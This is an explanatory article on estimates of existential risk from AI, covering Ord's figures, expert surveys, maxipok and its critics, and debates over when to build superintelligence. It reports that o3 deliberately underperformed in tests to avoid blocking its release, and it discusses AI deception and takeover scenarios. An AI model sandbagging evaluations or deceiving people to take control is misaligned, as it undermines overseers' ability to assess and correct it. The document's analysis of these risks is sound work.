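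The reassurance about agents had faded by November 2025. Companies were by then also training language models by reward, and Ord said on the podcast episode *Toby Ord - Will AI Destroy Humanity?* that this had made them more like agents again. He described tests in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly after reading that a high score would prevent its release. Ord considered the case for existential risk from AI less speculative than in 2020, though he still thought AI might turn out well. He listed four dangers: takeover by AI, a seizure of power by people using AI, weapons such as engineered viruses that AI helps someone build, and a gradual loss of human control. He did not know which was the greatest, and noted that some remedies for one make others worse.

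In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that had at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He now wants a moratorium on superintelligence, but his latest statement on the 1-in-10 estimate appears to be from 2024.

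An even chance of such AI by 2038 is hard to reconcile with the original calculation, because it implies a chance well above 50% over the whole century. Raising the first part of the calculation to 90% and leaving the second at 20% would give a risk of 18%. That is within Ord's factor of three, and he may have become more hopeful about the second part, but the calculation behind the 1 in 10 needs updating.

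### Surveys and forecasts

Bostrom's published figures cover existential risk from all causes, so they should be compared with Ord's total, not his AI estimate. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the probability below 25%. In 2013 he reported that people who had studied the question typically gave 10 to 20% for the century. Ord's total of 1 in 6, or about 17%, falls within that range. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Bostrom and Ord worked for years at the same Oxford institute and drew on many of the same arguments.

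A February 2026 survey produced higher numbers. It polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work, and 59 of them let the organizers publish their answers. They put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, and some respondents noted that disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe if human values survived.

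People who think the risk is small rarely make a career of preventing it, so a high average was likely from the start, as the organizers acknowledged. One critic added that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then recommended memos promoting some of those ideas before polling the attendees. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much.

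Of the same 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources to go to preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents on average leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and almost all of that lean came from those who expected human-level AI after 2032. Only 15% put technical AI safety research among the fields most in need of significantly more money, while far more chose advocacy and policy. These answers are about where additional resources should go, so they don't show that respondents thought an AI takeover unlikely.

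Wider groups disagree far more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Estimates of timing also varied widely in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covered 2,778 researchers. The middle half of their dates for a 50% chance of full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. At the summit, the middle half of answers to a similar question ran only from 2031 to 2036.

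### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Ord's 1 in 10 is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which could happen without human extinction. Many people read it as the chance that AI will kill everyone. Wiblin introduced the table that way in 2020, but later in the interview Ord said he was not claiming that AI was an extinction risk. An AI that took over might keep humans alive because it found them interesting. That would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its future.

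Ryan Greenblatt estimated the difference in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. His main reason is that keeping people alive would take few resources. An AI that expanded its industry without limit would destroy the conditions for human life, but sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep them alive might save them. Greenblatt thinks such a wish is about 85% likely, and he puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. The rest of the 25% comes from AIs that kill people to win or keep power, or that actively want them dead.

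These are guesses multiplied together, so a different guess at one step changes the result. A reader who accepted much of Greenblatt's reasoning put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction the likely result of a takeover. If Greenblatt is right and Ord's 1-in-10 risk comes entirely from takeovers, the chance of extinction from AI is about 2.5%.

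Public debate often conflates the risk of existential catastrophe with the risk of extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), uses "x-risk", the usual short form of "existential risk", to mean only extinction by AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This is a much stronger claim than Ord's 1 in 10, because it covers a narrower outcome and a decade rather than a century.

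### What a personal probability is worth

Hubinger's number drew the complaint that such figures look more scientific than they are. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support them and that a percentage makes a guess seem authoritative. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likewise suggests that people make up a number because the problem is too complicated for them to grasp in full.

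Ord accepts that his estimates are subjective and says that his book's arguments do not compel readers to adopt them. He published the estimates because words like "serious" could describe a risk of one in a million or one in ten, and he thought it would be almost irresponsible to leave readers guessing which he meant. Because he gave numbers, readers can see that Fodor disagreed with him about control and not about the arrival of advanced AI.

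Nobody can check these estimates the way they would check a weather forecaster's, by counting how often it rains on days with a 10% forecast. A century without a catastrophe would be compatible with both Ord's 10% and Fodor's 0.05%. Averaging many opinions doesn't solve this, since the average depends on whom the survey invites and how much the respondents have influenced one another.

Ord also rejects the idea that people should give such a dramatic claim a tiny probability until someone proves it. If AI may well surpass humans, he sees no reason to start by assuming that humans will almost certainly stay in charge. His interviewer Arden Koehler objected that this could justify worrying about anything people know little about. Ord agreed that ignorance alone was not enough. His concern depends on the arguments that intelligence gave humans their power over other species and that an AI pursuing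 a goal would have reason to deceive people and take control. Evidence about how AI systems behave can strengthen or weaken the second argument, but it cannot yet provide a measured probability.

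## What the case implies for AI priorities

If losing the future is far worse than any disaster humanity can recover from, people who want to do the most good should work where they can most reduce existential risk. In 2002, Bostrom turned this into a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The name "maxipok" echoes maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom explains that maximin fails here because nobody can reduce existential risk to zero. A collapse of the physical vacuum that began in a remote galaxy could in theory reach Earth at any moment. The worst case of every action is therefore extinction, and a follower of maximin should do whatever is most enjoyable before the end. Maxipok takes account of probabilities, so cutting the chance of catastrophe from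 10% to 9% counts as progress even though the worst case stays the same.

Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, since morality has other aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He means it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, mainly to help them choose between projects. Altruism is scarce, and reducing existential risks is less satisfying than giving visible help because those risks have not yet hurt anyone.

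### Three AI disasters

Here are three disasters that AI might cause. In the first, terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 100 million people, and the world recovers. In the second, an AI system takes permanent control but keeps humans alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to the way people conserve giant pandas. In the third, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to rule forever. Bostrom described a version of this dictatorship in 2002.

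| Disaster | Immediate deaths | Humanity's future | Rank by deaths | Rank by lost potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attack | 100 million | Recovers | Worst | Least bad |
| Permanent AI takeover | Few or none | Almost all lost | Joint second | Joint worst |
| Permanent dictatorship | Few or none | Almost all lost, if the regime is bad enough | Joint second | Joint worst |

The two rankings can lead to very different budgets. Suppose one programme would lower the chance of the attack by a percentage point, and another, at the same cost, would lower the chance of the takeover by a thousandth of a percentage point. The first would prevent an expected million deaths. The second might prevent none, but on Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives, it would preserve an expected hundred billion of them.

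This result depends on humanity having a long future. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, the programme against the takeover would preserve only about 60,000 lives, so the programme against the attack would be the better choice. Someone who accepts the definition of existential catastrophe still needs a view about how long humanity will last before deciding what to fund.

The takeover and the dictatorship rank together but require different work. Technical alignment research might prevent the takeover, but it could make the dictatorship easier, because a dictator needs AI that obeys him. Preventing the dictatorship requires limits on who controls the most capable systems, and most respondents to the February 2026 survey wanted more spending in this area. Some safeguards against one danger also increase another. Bostrom warns that a global authority strong enough to monitor everyone for dangerous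 technology could itself become a permanent repressive regime.

### How recoverable disasters raise existential risk

A disaster that humanity could survive may still make a later existential catastrophe more likely. Ord calls anything that raises existential risk in this way a "risk factor". His main example is war between great powers, which could speed up the development of new weapons and destroy the trust that countries need to manage dangerous technology. In *The Precipice* he judged that such war adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the century, more than all natural risks combined.

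The AI-aided attack could be a risk factor too. Governments might blame each other for the virus, or rush to build military AI with fewer precautions. If the future holds 10^16 lives, the attack would need to raise existential risk by only a millionth of a percentage point for the expected loss of future lives to match the 100 million deaths. In the constant-risk model, it would need to raise the risk by about 1.7 percentage points, which is much less plausible for a single attack.

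Bostrom thinks that the indirect effect of saving a billion people on existential risk would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit to them, but that this effect could be positive or negative. The same uncertainty applies to disasters. Bostrom suggests that a major catastrophe might finally persuade people to take existential risk seriously, though he calls this the worst possible way to learn.

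Supporters of almost any good cause could claim that it indirectly reduces existential risk, so the claim needs a specific mechanism and some idea of what the money would achieve. In 2002, Bostrom thought a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risk but would have a negligible effect if spent on world peace. In 2013, he also worried that new funding would drift towards global catastrophic risks that involve little or no existential risk.

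### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund

Some measures are worth funding whether or not existential risk takes priority. Bostrom noted in 2002 that disease monitoring, stockpiles of medicines and quarantine drills would help against both limited epidemics and a pandemic that threatened everyone. He thought spending more of the defence budget on them would probably be cost-effective even without counting existential risk.

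Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more to prevent catastrophes works in the same way. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they set rules for roads or air quality. American agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million. The United States has about 340 million people, so a programme that cut the chance of a catastrophe killing all of them by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, a benefit of $3.4 trillion. This simplified estimate leaves out everyone abroad and everyone not yet born. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as governments committed to longtermism.

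The remaining difference affects which projects get funded. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges that would keep a small number of people alive through a global catastrophe. A refuge saves too few people to look worthwhile in an ordinary analysis, but its occupants might rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley think governments could still pay for some such projects, because many citizens care about humanity's future and would contribute a little to protect it.

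An agency concerned only with mass death would try to stop language models from helping people make viruses, and would pay for vaccines and checks on synthetic DNA orders. It would have little reason to study an AI takeover that killed no one. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include the freedom and welfare that living people lost in such a takeover, but not the losses to later generations.

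### MacAskill and Assadi's objection

Maxipok treats all okay outcomes alike. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi object that some okay outcomes could be much better than others, and that people alive today may be able to influence which one comes about. They summarize the argument in *Against Maxipok*.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Anyone following maxipok would choose the world government. But if a free future is worth 100, keeping separate states has an expected value of 99 and the world government is worth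 only 95.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With b for doing nothing and x for taking the action, the gain is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The left-hand term is the gain from reducing existential risk, and the right-hand term is the gain or loss from changing how good a surviving civilization is. For the world government they are +1 and −5, a net loss of 4. The result depends on the size of the risk. If the bioweapons carried a 10% risk of extinction and the world government removed all of it, the government would be the better choice, with a value of 95 compared with 90 without it.

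Maxipok is a safe guide if the right-hand term hardly ever matters. That would be true if almost every possible future were either near-best or near-worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. In a passage they quote, Bostrom wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy. One is that any reasonably good civilization might gradually discover what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or arrange never to hear the arguments. Another is that there might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that a hundred billion happy people on a thriving Earth would come close to it. But suffering seems to have no matching limit. With some 10^22 star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of filling them with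 misery would outweigh all the possible good, and extinction might look desirable.

MacAskill and Assadi take the remaining defence of Dichotomy more seriously. The best use of matter and energy might produce thousands of times more value than almost any other likely use, in which case any future that missed it would be nearly worthless. They are agnostic about this claim, but argue that Dichotomy could fail even if the claim is true, because different groups may divide up the resources. If one group controlled 30% of the star systems and used them in the best way, the future would have about 30% of its possible value. The original division could last, because star systems may be easy to defend.

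MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become fixed for a very long time, is at least as likely this century as extinction. An AI system could enforce a constitution for that long by copying itself, storing backups and checking that its goals had not changed. People could influence lock-in by spreading control of advanced AI among several countries or companies, settling the legal rights of digital minds carefully, or writing treaties that expire unless governments renew them. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

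One possible defense of maxipok is that nothing short of extinction has permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify a different rule, maximizing the chance that a civilization of human origin survives. That rule gives little reason to work on alignment, since an AI that killed everyone could carry on such a civilization itself.

A better defence is that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so exceptions do not refute it. It only has to lead people to better decisions than the other rules they might realistically follow. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Their example of a world government is a good counterexample to that claim, but it does not show how often such cases arise. Many harmful lock-ins might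 also be drastic enough to count as existential catastrophes. And rival governments may find it easier to agree on avoiding extinction than on which values should shape the future.

Even so, the objection is strong enough to rule out using maxipok alone. A permanent dictator's values could make the future terrible, mediocre or fairly good, and it would be odd to care only about whether the result fell just above or just below the threshold for an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Maxipok* suggests a compatible second aim, which is to prepare the world for a good process of reflection about its future without yet committing to a particular version of that process.

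### How fast to build superintelligence

People who accept all of Bostrom and Ord's premises can still disagree about how soon to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In 2002 Bostrom wanted it built early. He argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Once built, it could advise on policy and help develop defences against other technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

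On the impersonal view, delay itself loses almost nothing, because the future could be so long. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom called even several million years "brief" on this scale. The main drawback of waiting is exposure to other dangers. Ord's estimates for everything except AI total about 9% per century, or 0.09 percentage points a year. Suppose superintelligence would end those dangers but would carry Ord's 10% risk if launched now, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk. Waiting one year would cut the AI risk by one percentage point, about eleven times the risk added by the delay. Waiting would remain worthwhile for about 23 years, until the AI risk was just under 1%, provided that nobody else launched in the meantime.

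Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different answer by considering only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

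(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below about 97%. At a 10% risk, people would gain an expected 1,260 years in place of their 40.

This result depends mostly on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The model also compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while AI becomes safer, but one person in forty dies each year. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, his formula favors launching immediately when the initial risk is 10%, after about eight months when it is 20%, and after about nine years when it is 50%.

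At Ord's 10% risk and the same rate of safety progress, launching at once is best for existing people, while waiting decades is best for humanity's whole future. Better estimates of AI risk would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whose lives count. The two views also differ on a permanent AI takeover. In 2026 Bostrom notes that existing people might rationally accept an even higher chance of misaligned AI than of extinction, because such an AI might not kill everyone. On the impersonal view, the loss would be almost as great even if they survived.

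Bostrom also examines more detailed models, and in many of them the best plan is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Researchers could learn the most during that pause because they would have the actual system to test. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He leaves the impersonal view for later work, sets aside the moral status of digital minds, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. No one fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

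The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers are not enough. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the impersonal one, since policymakers might act on it in the meantime. Häggström cares about future generations, and the model gives that preference no weight. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

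Bostrom partly allows for caution, since some of his models give less weight to extra years in an already long life and so imply a longer wait before launching superintelligence. But this doesn't resolve the problem of consent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery, which a patient can refuse, but a launch would impose the risk on everyone.

Ord gives similar weight to public agreement. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence because humanity had not established that creating it would be safe or legitimate. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause suggests that work will resume automatically, while a moratorium stays in force until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one as the danger becomes more visible. They might verify it with inspections, chips that report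 their location, or matched cuts in computing power. The superpowers used a similar kind of verification during the Cold War, when they sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them.

Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire. Computing power might accumulate during it, leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race when it ended. He suggests restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment, and thinks a long moratorium might become easier to maintain as people got used to it. Bostrom fears this effect because it could make a temporary ban permanent, which could amount to permanent stagnation, one of his classes of existential catastrophe.
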